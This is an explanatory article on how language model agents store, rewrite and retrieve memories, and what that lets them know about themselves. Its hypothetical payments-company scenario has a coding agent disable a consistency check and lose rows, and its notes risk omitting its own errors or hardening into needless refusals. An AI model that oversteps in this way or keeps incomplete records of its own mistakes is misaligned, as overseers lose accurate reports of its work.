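# Memory Retrieval and External Memory in Language Model Agents, and What They Let a Model Know About Itself

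## Where a model's knowledge of itself can come from

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. A token is a fragment of text, about four characters long in English, and the program writes by choosing one token after another. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until its predictions are good. Whatever the model knows before it receives a prompt is stored in those weights.

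A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file editor or a web browser, so it can act over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, builds its prompts, runs its tools and manages its memory.

People often ask an agent about itself, such as which version a chatbot is or whether a coding agent has seen a certain bug before. A correct answer draws on self-knowledge, which here means correct information a model has about its own identity, history, abilities or tendencies, whether or not it comes from introspection. An agent that looks up its version number in a configuration file has self-knowledge in this sense, and so does one that learned the number in training. How far anyone should trust the answer depends a good deal on how the model got the information.

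### What a model starts from

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes language models as "stateless function approximators". The prompt *x* and the model's weights θ alone determine a probability distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over continuations *y*. "Stateless" means that a call leaves the model unchanged, so two calls share only the weights unless somebody copies text from one into the prompt of the other.

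Commercial services work this way at the interface. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide to calling its Claude models from software, tells developers to send the full conversation history with each request. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". When somebody types a tenth message into a chat, the software sends the nine earlier exchanges with it, and the model computes its reply from the whole transcript.

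Both companies can also store the transcript on their own servers. OpenAI's conversation objects persist across sessions and devices, while Anthropic has a version in beta that expires five minutes after the last request. This changes who stores the transcript but doesn't give the model a memory of its own, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier input in a chain of responses as input each time. Providers also temporarily cache some intermediate computations to avoid repeating work on text the model has already processed. These caches only speed up processing of the same text. *Agent Memory* (2026), a paper on the computing costs of long-running agents, notes that they fail across sessions because servers evict them to free space.

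A model's context window is the text it can read at once when it produces its next output. The window has a fixed size, and OpenAI counts the prompt, the reply and any intermediate reasoning against it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* compares an example window of 128,000 tokens with a text of 500,000 words, or about 670,000 tokens. An agent that works for several days and accumulates tool outputs will outgrow a 128,000-token window.

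So continuity between sessions has to come from stored text. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts every session with a fresh context window and loads previously saved files into it. *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, a prompt published by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, instructs the model to assume that its context might reset at any moment and warns that it risks losing any progress it has not written to its memory directory.

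### Weights, context and store

A fact about a model can be in its weights, in its current context, or in an external memory. The external memory, also called the store, consists of records outside the weights and the context, from which the scaffold or the model can fetch text.

Training sets a model's weights. People wrote most of the training text, and developers selected it and added examples of the behaviour they wanted, but no one chose where in the weights each fact would be stored. This makes the weights hard to inspect. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, rates memory inside the model as having the weakest support for auditing and deletion. In an ordinary deployed model, the weights change only when a developer trains it again. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research systems, such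 as Titans, that update some of their parameters during use, a technique called test-time training. A model doesn't need to look up what its weights hold, because they take part in every computation.

A model's context contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, tool outputs, and the model's own earlier replies. It changes at every turn. The model can use everything in it without a search, though not always equally well, and the context is lost when the session ends unless something saves it. The label on a message is also weaker evidence of who wrote it than it appears. OpenAI presumes that messages with the assistant label came from the model in previous interactions, but Anthropic tells developers that they can write such messages themselves, and a model will generally continue another model's history as if it were its own.

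The store can have as many authors as the context, and it persists after the session ends. In Claude Code, people write instruction files, and the model writes separate notes based on the corrections and preferences it encounters. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing memory for software agents, also includes things that agents leave behind but don't intend as memories, such as patches and file snapshots. Later sessions often read these. Anyone with access can change a store at any time, even when no model is running. Han and colleagues rate external memory highest for provenance (the record of who or what wrote a memory, when, and from which source), but a system still has to keep that record.

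A stored fact cannot affect an answer until it is retrieved. At the start of a conversation, for example, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's own memory index, whichever limit comes first. According to Anthropic, the detailed notes stay on disk until the model opens them. The model can therefore answer without using a note that is accurate, recent and relevant.

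Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as a pair of equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t\big)$$

At step *t* the agent receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message. The function $\mathcal{R}$ retrieves relevant text from the memory $M_t$, and the model $\pi_\theta$ turns the input, the retrieved text and the current goals $g_t$ into an action $a_t$. Then $\mathcal{U}$ updates the memory using what happened, including feedback from the environment $o_t$ and any reward signal $r_t$. Because θ, unlike the memory, has no time index, all learning between sessions has to pass through *M*, and it affects the agent's actions only through what $\mathcal{R}$ returns. Du also points out that the two equations form a loop in which the agent's actions shape what it writes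 down and the written record shapes later actions, so one bad entry can do damage for many steps.

Reading from a large store requires an index, a structure that maps a cue to stored records. A keyword index maps words to an agent's notes, just as the index at the back of a book maps words to page numbers. Without an index, the software would have to go through every record each time.

An index can also work by meaning. A program converts each record into an embedding, a list of numbers, and has learned to give texts of similar meaning similar lists. A search converts the question the same way and returns the records with the closest embeddings, even if they share no words with the question.

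Retrieval-augmented generation fetches records and places them in the context window before the model answers. In its original form, from 2020, the records were Wikipedia passages. An agent's store differs because, as *Agent Memory* observes, the agent's own interactions produce it, and later sessions may summarise, link or rewrite its contents.

### Identity, history and abilities

The information people want about a model falls into three kinds, and the weights are not equally good for all of them.

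Identity covers a model's name, version and role. Developers can teach a model its name and maker by including training examples in which it states them. But most of the training text is older than the model, so it describes the model's predecessors, if it describes any model of that family at all. The role usually comes from the context, since the same weights may serve as a tutor in one product and a programmer in another, each with its own instructions.

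History means what the agent did in earlier sessions. The weights contain no record of sessions that took place after training. A developer could later train on the transcripts, but that would produce a new set of weights, and OpenAI says it does not train on data sent through its API unless the customer explicitly consents. It is also odd to ask a model what it did yesterday, because the same weights may have been running a huge number of conversations at once for unrelated people. In a question about history, "you" is best taken to mean the agent together with its store, which determines which of those conversations belong to the agent's past.

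It is harder to say where a model's knowledge of its abilities and tendencies comes from, because having one is easily confused with knowing about it. If an agent regularly gives estimates that are too short, its weights contribute to that habit, but they may not contain a correct description of it that the model could report. Training text contains a great deal about how AI systems behave in general, and a model can apply this to itself. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. An agent's success also depends on its tools and on the particular code it works with, which its training may never have covered.

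A memory store can fill part of this gap with a track record, a list of the agent's past attempts and their outcomes. But anyone else who reads the list can draw the same conclusions. A model has privileged access only if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same records would lack, so an agent can have plenty of self-knowledge without privileged access.

### A coding agent with 1,000 notes

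Suppose a payments company has used a coding agent for fourteen months. At the end of each session, the model writes a note of about 300 words on what it changed, what remains to be done and what it told people. There are now 1,000 notes. In the ninth month, the company replaced the model with a newer one but kept the notes.

The notes come to roughly 400,000 tokens, using the ratio of words to tokens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. That is about three times what a 128,000-token window can hold, though it would fit in the million-token windows that Anthropic lists for some of its models. The scaffold searches the notes and loads a few at a time. An engineer opens a session and asks three questions.

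**"Have you worked on this service before?"** The agent can tell which service the engineer means from the open folder, which is called *settlement*. One matching note is then enough for a yes. A search for the name would find one quickly, and the agent wouldn't need to understand much of what the note contains. A no is much harder to justify, because it is only as reliable as the search. Suppose the service was called *ledger-sync* until last spring and all twelve notes about it use the old name. The search returns nothing, and the agent wrongly tells the engineer that it hasn't worked on the service.

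**"What did you promise the team?"** To answer this, the agent needs the content of a particular record, but the question contains few words to search with. The note may read "told the payments team the rollback script will be ready before the March release", which doesn't include the word "promise". Du gives a similar case, in which a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the useful record is a log from two sessions earlier, not the sentence most like the question. The agent also needs a second note, which records that two weeks later it agreed with the team to move the date to April. If the search returns only the earlier note, the agent will state a real promise that no longer holds, and nothing in that note will show that the date changed. The older model wrote both notes, but the team will still expect the script.

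**"Do you usually underestimate how long migrations take?"** A migration is the transfer of data or software from one system to another, and engineers are used to migrations taking longer than planned. No single note contains the answer, so the agent has to find every migration it has carried out, compare the estimated and actual durations, and count the overruns. Say there were 40 migrations, and the notes give both figures for 26 of them. If 11 of those overran and 15 finished on time or early, the answer on this evidence is no, with some doubt about the 14 that have no figures.

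An agent could easily get this wrong while appearing to have checked. If the scaffold fetches the five notes closest in meaning to the question, they will probably be about migrations that dragged on, because those are the notes that mention underestimating. The general knowledge in the weights also favors a yes, since so much writing about software is about projects that ran late. The agent would then say yes and cite five accurate examples.

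## How an agent writes its memories

The model never recorded figures for 14 of the 40 migrations in the payments company's notes, so no search could retrieve those figures. What an agent can learn about its past depends first on what went into the store and then on how later edits changed it.

A record usually goes through several steps. When something happens in a session, such as a failed test or a request from an engineer, the model or the scaffold decides whether to keep it. One of them then saves the text unchanged or rewrites it as a short fact. Later, the system may merge the record with older ones, correct it or delete it. Du expects a well-designed memory to summarise, prioritise and remove duplicates as it goes, not just append each new entry. Facts about the agent can be lost at any of these steps.

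### Who decides what to keep

Many later designs build on two systems from 2023. *Generative Agents*, by Park and colleagues, simulated a town of 25 characters. As Du describes it, the software logged each character's observations, such as seeing another character paint in the park, and gave every entry a time, an importance score and an embedding. Most of the selection happened during retrieval, when a search weighed how recent, important and relevant each entry was. *MemGPT*, by Packer and colleagues, gave the model more control over what to store. It treated the context window like a computer's main memory, backed by two larger stores, and the model called a function to save information.

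Fixed rules, such as "summarise every 20 turns", are easy to debug but ignore what was said. If the model decides instead, the result depends on how well it follows instructions and how clearly the prompt explains the memory functions. Du also describes a third approach, in which developers train a model with reinforcement learning to store, update and discard records. This training is expensive, but one such model learned to summarise before its context was full.

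Like MemGPT, Anthropic lets the model decide what to save, but it uses ordinary files. Anthropic's developer guide, *Memory tool*, lists six commands that let Claude view, create, rename or delete a file, insert a line, or replace text. Claude requests each operation, and the developer's application carries it out. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works. This instruction favours records about the agent, since its progress consists of things it has done.

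For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features, and that every session update the log before it ends. The agent should mark a feature complete only after testing it end to end. Otherwise it might wrongly record that its own code works, and the next session would build on that false record.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, the model saved something only when it had a strong cue, such as a user saying "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, this could feel like talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws memories from past chats without being asked. A new version in June 2026 made this process the basis of the whole memory system.

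The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the results of OpenAI's own tests. Success at recalling facts about the user rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new version. OpenAI wants memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current, and a system could do all of this without recording that ChatGPT gave someone a wrong answer last week. That makes sense for a personal assistant, but it means the agent's own mistakes and commitments may never be stored, however much the system improves.

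### Logs, facts and reflections

The simplest way for an agent to save a memory is to keep the raw log. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines this kind of storage as having one entry per run, which contains that run's observations and actions in order. A raw log includes the agent's mistakes, whether or not anyone noticed them. It also grows with every session, and the relevant line may be among thousands of lines of tool output.

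Extraction produces much shorter memories. Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, built a system in which a small model, GPT-4o-mini, reads each message and picks out entities of nine types, including people, events, preferences and goals. It links them by named relationships, so the store becomes a graph of notes. Before adding a note, the software checks for an existing one with the same type and title or a nearly identical embedding, and treats a match as the same entity.

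The extractor takes facts about the user from the user's messages. From the assistant's messages, it takes facts about the user that the assistant mentions or confirms, along with factual claims and recommendations. A promise such as "I'll have the rollback script ready before March" doesn't clearly belong to either group. The extractor might record it as a goal or an event, but it has no instruction to look for promises.

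Rusu and colleagues compared the graph with a plain store of raw messages on LongMemEval, a test of 500 questions about long chat histories. A language model judged 53.6% of the answers from raw messages correct and 45.4% of those from the graph. The difference was largest on the 56 questions about something the assistant had said earlier, where the score was 91.1% with raw messages and 60.7% with the graph. Some of this difference may be due to the search, since the two stores also used different retrieval methods, and a stronger extractor might do better. Still, these questions are the closest in the test to "What did you promise the team?", and answering them depends a good deal on the exact words of a reply.

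A reflection is a more general statement that the model draws from several records. In Du's example, a user corrects the date format three times, and the system then records that the user prefers the day before the month. Generative Agents periodically wrote such reflections from its log. Luo and colleagues call the equivalent for an agent's work "experience", meaning a small set of rules drawn from many similar runs.

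Reflections could be very useful for questions about the agent's tendencies. If the coding agent had counted its migrations and written "11 of 26 migrations with figures overran", one retrieved note would answer the engineer's third question. But the model might just as easily have read five notes about bad migrations and written "I underestimate migrations". Someone who finds that sentence a year later can't tell how many cases it was based on.

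Files that the agent edits itself can contain several kinds of memory. A single progress file might have a pasted error message, a fact about the database and a general lesson, and they may all look equally reliable to the agent in its next session. Some agents also have a file that describes their own character and role, which raises separate problems.

### How much extraction gets wrong

Most memory tests score a system's answers to questions at the end, which doesn't reveal whether the system failed to save a fact or failed to find it. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) instead checked the memory store after each session. They generated long conversations for 20 simulated users, with 14,948 annotated facts that a memory system should save or revise. GPT-4o compared these facts with what each system had written.

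The table gives results for the shorter version of the test, in which each user's history averages about 160,000 tokens. To measure resistance to false memories, Chen and colleagues had the assistant mention something untrue about the user, who neither confirmed nor denied it. A good system should leave the untrue claim out of its memories.

| System | Expected facts saved | Saved facts that were accurate | False memories kept out | Updates made correctly | Updates missed |
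|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 55.7% | 24.5% | 75.2% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 94.3% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 37.5% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% |

Zep has no extraction figures because it offers no way to list what it saved from a session. Four of the other five systems saved fewer than half the facts they should have. This explains most of the missed updates, because a system can't revise a fact it never saved. It also makes the low rate of wrong updates, under 2% for every system, weaker evidence that the systems update facts correctly.

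Saving more facts also meant saving more false ones. MemOS saved the most facts but kept out only 44.9% of the false memories. When Chen and colleagues padded each history to about a million tokens with irrelevant conversation, MemOS kept out just 28.9%. Mem0, by contrast, saved only 3.2% of the expected facts from the padded histories.

The false memories came from the assistant. In one of the paper's examples, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user's reply names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. If an agent writes memories from its own replies, it can retrieve a mistake from one session as a record in the next, and the model may then treat it as evidence.

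Newer systems seem to do much better. *MemReader* (2026) reports that a small model trained for extraction saved 96.6% of the expected facts on the same test, made 94.6% of the updates correctly and missed 5.1%. These are its developers' own results, and *HaluMem* also has authors at MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, so independent tests would help. I put more weight on the size of the improvement than on the exact ranking.

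Neither set of figures covers memories about the agent itself. HaluMem's annotated facts are about the user's traits, relationships and life events, because Chen and colleagues treat personalisation as the purpose of memory systems. A system could score 100% without recording any promise the assistant made.

### Merging and rewriting

Over many sessions, a store accumulates duplicates and contradictions. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a scheduled clean-up in May 2026, which Anthropic also calls dreaming. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the process reads an existing store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions, then writes a new store. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. The original store is unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new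 one if needed.

Developers can also tell the process what to focus on. Anthropic's sample instruction is "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes." This instruction is reasonable for keeping a store tidy, but a coding agent's mistakes are most likely to be recorded in its one-off debugging notes. Ten one-off mistakes might also have the same cause, which nobody will discover if each clean-up leaves them out.

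OpenAI's process rewrites memories as time passes. In its example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. However, the date passing doesn't show that the user went, since they may have cancelled. The same kind of rewrite would do more harm to a record of the agent's commitments if it turned "will deliver the script in March" into "delivered the script in March".

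Repeated rewriting can also damage correct records. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, showed it the puzzles with their correct solutions one at a time, and had it revise a set of written lessons after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved about 53% of the same puzzles with the lessons in its context. When it wrote the lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

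The first experiment used only 19 puzzles, all of which the model had already solved, so its accuracy could not improve. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of revision and 38.5% after ten. Since the solutions were correct throughout, the errors must have come from the rewriting.

Zhang and colleagues found three causes. The model grouped puzzles that had little in common, wrote rules that fitted only the examples it had seen, and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. The last cause matters most for facts about an agent. A couple of rounds of shortening could turn "The import failed when I ran it during the nightly backup", which describes one event, into "I can't run imports reliably", which is a claim about the agent's ability. In a similar example from Du, the instruction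 "never call the production database directly" survives one summary of the conversation but is gone by the third.

Stronger models don't avoid the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues also gave four models full control over their memory files for 400 steps, and each improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 went from 78% without memory to a peak of 80% and ended at 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%, so it still did better with memory than without it.

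In another experiment, agents could keep raw records, delete them or turn them into lessons. They mostly kept the raw records and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to write lessons every time. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't keep everything forever, because the history eventually gets too long to use. They advise treating the raw records as the main evidence and rewriting them only when there is a reason to.

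### Updating and forgetting

Correcting a record can remove information even when the correction is right. When the date for the rollback script moved, the coding agent could have used Anthropic's replacement command to change "March" to "April" in the original note instead of adding a second note. The engineer would then get the right date, but the note would no longer show that the agent had missed its first one. Someone checking whether the agent keeps to its estimates would need that information.

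Version histories help to some extent. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that in the stores for agents that run on Anthropic's servers, every change creates a permanent version of the file, and developers can go back to an earlier one. But the agent works with a directory of current files, so it will see only "April" unless someone also gives it the history. A dated line saying "moved from March to April" would keep both facts and add only a few words.

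Deletion keeps a store small. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files periodically if nothing has accessed them for a long time. Rusu and colleagues use a formula that gives each note a score:

$$\text{score} = 0.35\,r + 0.25\,f + 0.20\,c + 0.20\,a$$

Here *r* measures how recently the system used the note and halves every 90 days, *f* grows with the number of times the system used the note, and *c* grows with the number of links to other notes. The last term, *a*, falls with the note's age, halving every 1,000 messages. The system checks the scores every 400 messages and deletes any note that scores below 0.10.

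A note about a promise has *f* and *c* of zero if it has no links and no search has ever returned it. After 225 days and 2,500 messages, *r* and *a* have each gone through two and a half half-lives and fallen to about 0.177. The note's score is then 0.55 × 0.177, or about 0.097, and the system deletes it at the next check, whether or not the agent has kept the promise.

In the experiment, one round of deletion removed 9.8% of the notes and lowered judged accuracy from 30.0% to 28.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. So most of what the formula removed was of little use for those questions. An unkept promise is a harder case, because people may not ask about it until something has gone wrong, and by then the note about it will have gone unused for a long time.

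### One session in two stores

Suppose an engineer called Priya asks the coding agent to move the *ledger-sync* tables to a new database. The agent estimates that the move will take two hours, but it takes five. During the move, the agent turns off a consistency check on a test database, loses 300 rows and restores them from a backup. It tells the payments team that the rollback script will be ready before the March release if the database team gives it access in time. Priya also mentions that she prefers small code changes.

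One possible store uses an extractor with instructions like those of Rusu and colleagues. The other is a progress file, in which the model writes a note at the end of the session. They might end up with the following:

| What happened | Extracted facts | Progress file |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's preference | "Priya prefers small code changes" | Nothing |
| The migration | "The ledger-sync tables are in the new database" | "I moved the ledger-sync tables to the new database" |
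| The estimate | Nothing | "Estimated 2 hours, took 5" |
| The lost rows | Nothing | "Turned off the consistency check on the test database, lost 300 rows, restored them from backup" |
| The promise | "Rollback script due before the March release" | "Told the payments team the rollback script will be ready before the March release if we get database access" |

The extracted facts are all true and would help the agent work with Priya, but they contain almost nothing about the agent itself. The record of the migration omits who carried it out, so it gives only weak support for answering yes to "Have you worked on this service before?" The script's due date is recorded, but not who promised the script or the condition about access. The facts also include no estimates, so the agent has nothing to count when somebody asks about them.

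The engineer can find the answers to all three questions in the progress file, at least until the agent tidies it in a later session. The agent might then combine the five-hour migration with a few similar ones and write "migrations take longer than I estimate", which is wrong for 15 of the 26 migrations with figures. It might also shorten the note about the lost rows to "never turn off consistency checks", and would then refuse to turn them off even on an empty test database, where doing so is harmless.

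The file also depends on what the model noticed. If the agent had never seen that 300 rows were missing, its note would describe a successful migration, and the agent would read that account in every later session. The raw transcript would still contain the command that turned off the check, so someone who kept the transcript could find out what happened.

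## Recall by keyword

The agent could answer all three of the engineer's questions using its note from Priya's session, but in a later session it would have to find that note among 1,000 others. The simplest way is keyword-indexed recall, in which the software fetches a record when a word in the query or conversation matches a word in the record or a keyword attached to it.

### Lorebooks

Fiction and role-play software uses a very basic form of this. A long story may have hundreds of characters and places, and the model only needs information about the few in the current scene. So the user writes an entry for each one and gives it trigger words, called keys. People call a collection of these entries a lorebook or World Info. The *World Info* part of the manual for SillyTavern, a program for chatting with fictional characters, explains the procedure in detail.

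Before the model replies, the program scans the latest messages for keys, and the user sets how many messages it scans. By default, matching ignores capitalization, and a one-word key must match a whole word, so "king" doesn't match "liking". The program then inserts the text of each matching entry into the prompt, up to a token budget. Entries the user has marked as always on go in first, followed by the others in an order the user sets. Once the budget runs out, the program leaves out the remaining entries, even if their keys matched.

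Inserted entries can trigger others. In SillyTavern's example, the entry for Bessie describes her as a cow who is friends with Rufus, and another entry describes Rufus as a dog. If a message mentions only Bessie, the program inserts her entry, finds the name Rufus in it and inserts his entry too.

This could help the coding agent with the renamed service. Suppose someone writes an entry with the key "settlement" that reads "The settlement service was called ledger-sync until last spring". When the engineer mentions *settlement*, the program inserts this entry, finds "ledger-sync" in it and matches the twelve old notes with that key. At about 400 tokens per note, a budget of 2,000 tokens would fit the entry and four of the notes. That is enough for the agent to answer that it has worked on the service, but someone had to foresee the problem and write the entry.

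The program inserts an entry's text without its keys or title. NovelAI's *Lorebook*, the guide to a similar feature in a story-writing service, therefore tells users to repeat the title in the text, because otherwise the model's input won't show what the entry is about. An entry titled "ledger-sync" with the text "Loses rows if the consistency check is off" would give the coding agent a warning that doesn't name the service.

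The model also gets no explanation of why an entry appeared. It can often guess, because the trigger word is usually in a recent visible message. But NovelAI warns that when one entry triggers another, the first may not be in the context, so the model may see only the second. SillyTavern also lets users keep an entry in the prompt for several messages after its trigger, or give it only a 50% chance of appearing. When an entry is missing, the model can't tell whether nobody used the trigger word, the budget ran out or the entry was left out at random.

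Users have to choose keys carefully. Xoul AI, another role-play service, advises against using "Sarah" as a key if Sarah is the main character, because the entry would appear constantly. Her full name or a rare nickname works better. At a payments company, "payments" would be a bad key for the same reason.

### Ranking notes by their words

A lorebook entry either matches or doesn't, which isn't enough when 100 notes contain a word and the context has room for five. Search engines therefore rank the matches, and many use a formula called BM25, short for "best matching", which came out of research in London in the 1980s and 1990s. *Understanding Scanned Receipts* (2020), which used the search library Lucene to match lines on shop receipts with products, gives Lucene's version:

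$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\text{IDF}(q_i)\cdot\frac{f(q_i,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(q_i,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

$$\text{IDF}(q_i)=\ln\left(1+\frac{N-n_i+0.5}{n_i+0.5}\right)$$

Here *D* is a note and *Q* is a query with words $q_1$ to $q_m$. The number of times $q_i$ occurs in the note is $f(q_i,D)$, the note's length in words is $|D|$, and avgdl is the average length of all the notes. *N* is the number of notes in the store, and $n_i$ is the number that contain $q_i$. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight, much as Xoul AI advises its users to do by hand.

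Developers choose the constants $k_1$ and $b$ by experiment. The receipts paper uses 1.2 for $k_1$ and 0.75 for $b$, while *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025), which describes a search-based assistant for students, gives 1.5 as the typical value of $k_1$. The constant $k_1$ limits the effect of repetition. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and a note of average length, the fraction in the formula is 1 for one mention of a word and 1.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 2.2. The constant $b$ sets the penalty for long notes, which contain more words and so match more queries by chance.

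Suppose the engineer asks the coding agent whether the rollback script is on schedule, and the scaffold searches for "rollback script". Two of the 1,000 notes are relevant. The March note contains the agent's original promise. In the April note, the agent wrote "Agreed with payments to deliver the revert tool in April". Both notes are 300 words long, which is the average. The March note contains "rollback" twice and "script" once.

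| Query word | Notes containing it | IDF | March note | April note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rollback | 9 | 4.66 | 4.66 × 1.375 = 6.40 | 0 |
| script | 120 | 2.12 | 2.12 × 1 = 2.12 | 0 |
| Total score | | | 8.52 | 0 |

The April note contains neither word, so every term in the sum is zero and the note scores zero for any $k_1$ and $b$. The agent will read the March note and give the engineer the old date. Search software often strips word endings, so "scripts" would match "script", but "rollback" still wouldn't match "revert".

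Adding "payments" to the query would hardly help. If 600 of the notes contain the word, its IDF is only 0.51, and the April note would score 0.51 along with hundreds of others. Without the "1 +" in the formula, the weight of "payments" would be about −0.41, so containing the word would lower a note's score.

BM25 also ignores word order. "I told the payments team the script was ready" and "The payments team told me the script was ready" contain nearly the same words, so they get nearly the same score, although the agent made the claim in the first and heard it in the second. The search can find both, but the model has to read them to tell who made the claim.

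### Searches the model runs itself

With a lorebook, and in the rollback example, the software takes its search words from the conversation. A developer can instead give the model a search tool and let it write the query. Coding agents can usually run grep, a command-line program that prints every line matching a pattern in a set of files, which can contain notes, code or transcripts of past chats.

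The model can then use its knowledge of language to choose the search terms. If it searches with a single pattern that matches "rollback", "revert" or "undo", it will find both the March note and the April note, and it can report the new date. The query stays in its context, so the model can also see why it got these notes, which a lorebook doesn't show.

A lorebook entry can appear even when the model doesn't know it needs it, but the model has to decide to use a search tool and then guess which words the record contains. The payments company's newer model may not use the same terms as the model that wrote the early notes.

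In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested how well keyword search works on chat histories. They used 116 questions from LongMemEval, the test Rusu and colleagues used to compare raw messages with extracted facts. Five models each searched the histories in two setups, a custom scaffold called Chronos and the coding agent made by the model's developer. The searches covered both the original messages and a list of dated events extracted from them.

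With grep results going straight into the context, the models in Chronos answered between 83.6% and 93.1% of the questions correctly. The results by type of question are more useful here:

| Model in Chronos, using grep | Something the assistant said earlier | Facts spread over several sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 74.2% |
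| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 72.6% |

"What did you promise the team?" is similar to the questions about the assistant's earlier statements, which the models answered almost perfectly. The question about migrations is more like those in the last column, because the agent has to collect facts from many sessions and one missed record can change the answer.

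There were probably only 13 questions about the assistant's statements, since one mistake in 13 gives a score of 92.3%. Chronos also adjusted its search advice to the type of question and, according to Sen and colleagues, started each question with the top 15 results of a search by meaning. The models may therefore have had good clues about which words to look for before they used grep.

The rest of the software made a big difference too. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with grep in Chronos but 76.7% in Claude Code. In a second experiment, which also included a run on the full histories, it scored 94.0% in Claude Code, so a gap of a few points between two setups is little evidence that one is better. Grep did better than search by meaning in all ten pairings of model and software in the first experiment, but not in every comparison in the second.

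Retrieval also fails if the model doesn't read the records it finds. Sen and colleagues saved search results to a file that the model then had to open or search. GPT-5.4's score in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fell from 93.1% to 55.2%, even though it was still using grep on the same histories. Sen and colleagues point out that this turns a single search into several steps, which an agent may not complete reliably.

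### Weights can work in only one direction

When a model recalls a fact from its weights instead of searching for it, which way a question is asked can matter. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model could learn "A is B" and still fail to answer a question that gave B and asked for A.

Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, training the finished model further on a small set of new texts about invented people, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Each set contained 30 facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. They then gave the model a description and asked for the name. The largest model was right 96.7% of the time when the training sentences had put the description first, but never when they had put the name first. In the latter case, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the set.

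The model could deduce "B is A" when "A is B" was in its context. Berglund and colleagues also trained it on other facts in both orders, hoping it would learn to reverse facts in general, but this didn't help with the facts it had seen in only one order.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because they couldn't see GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. Still, Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

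Some sentences have no valid reversal. "The settlement service is slow" doesn't imply that anything slow is the settlement service. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the problem using a relation and its inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of".

Later work reduced the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. They argued that a larger training set isn't enough, because most things come up rarely even in trillions of tokens. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) found that fine-tuned models could make some reversals if the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge. In *Memorization, Emergence,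 and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy almost equal. The curse is therefore not a fixed limit on language models, but it can still affect facts that appear in only one order in the training text.

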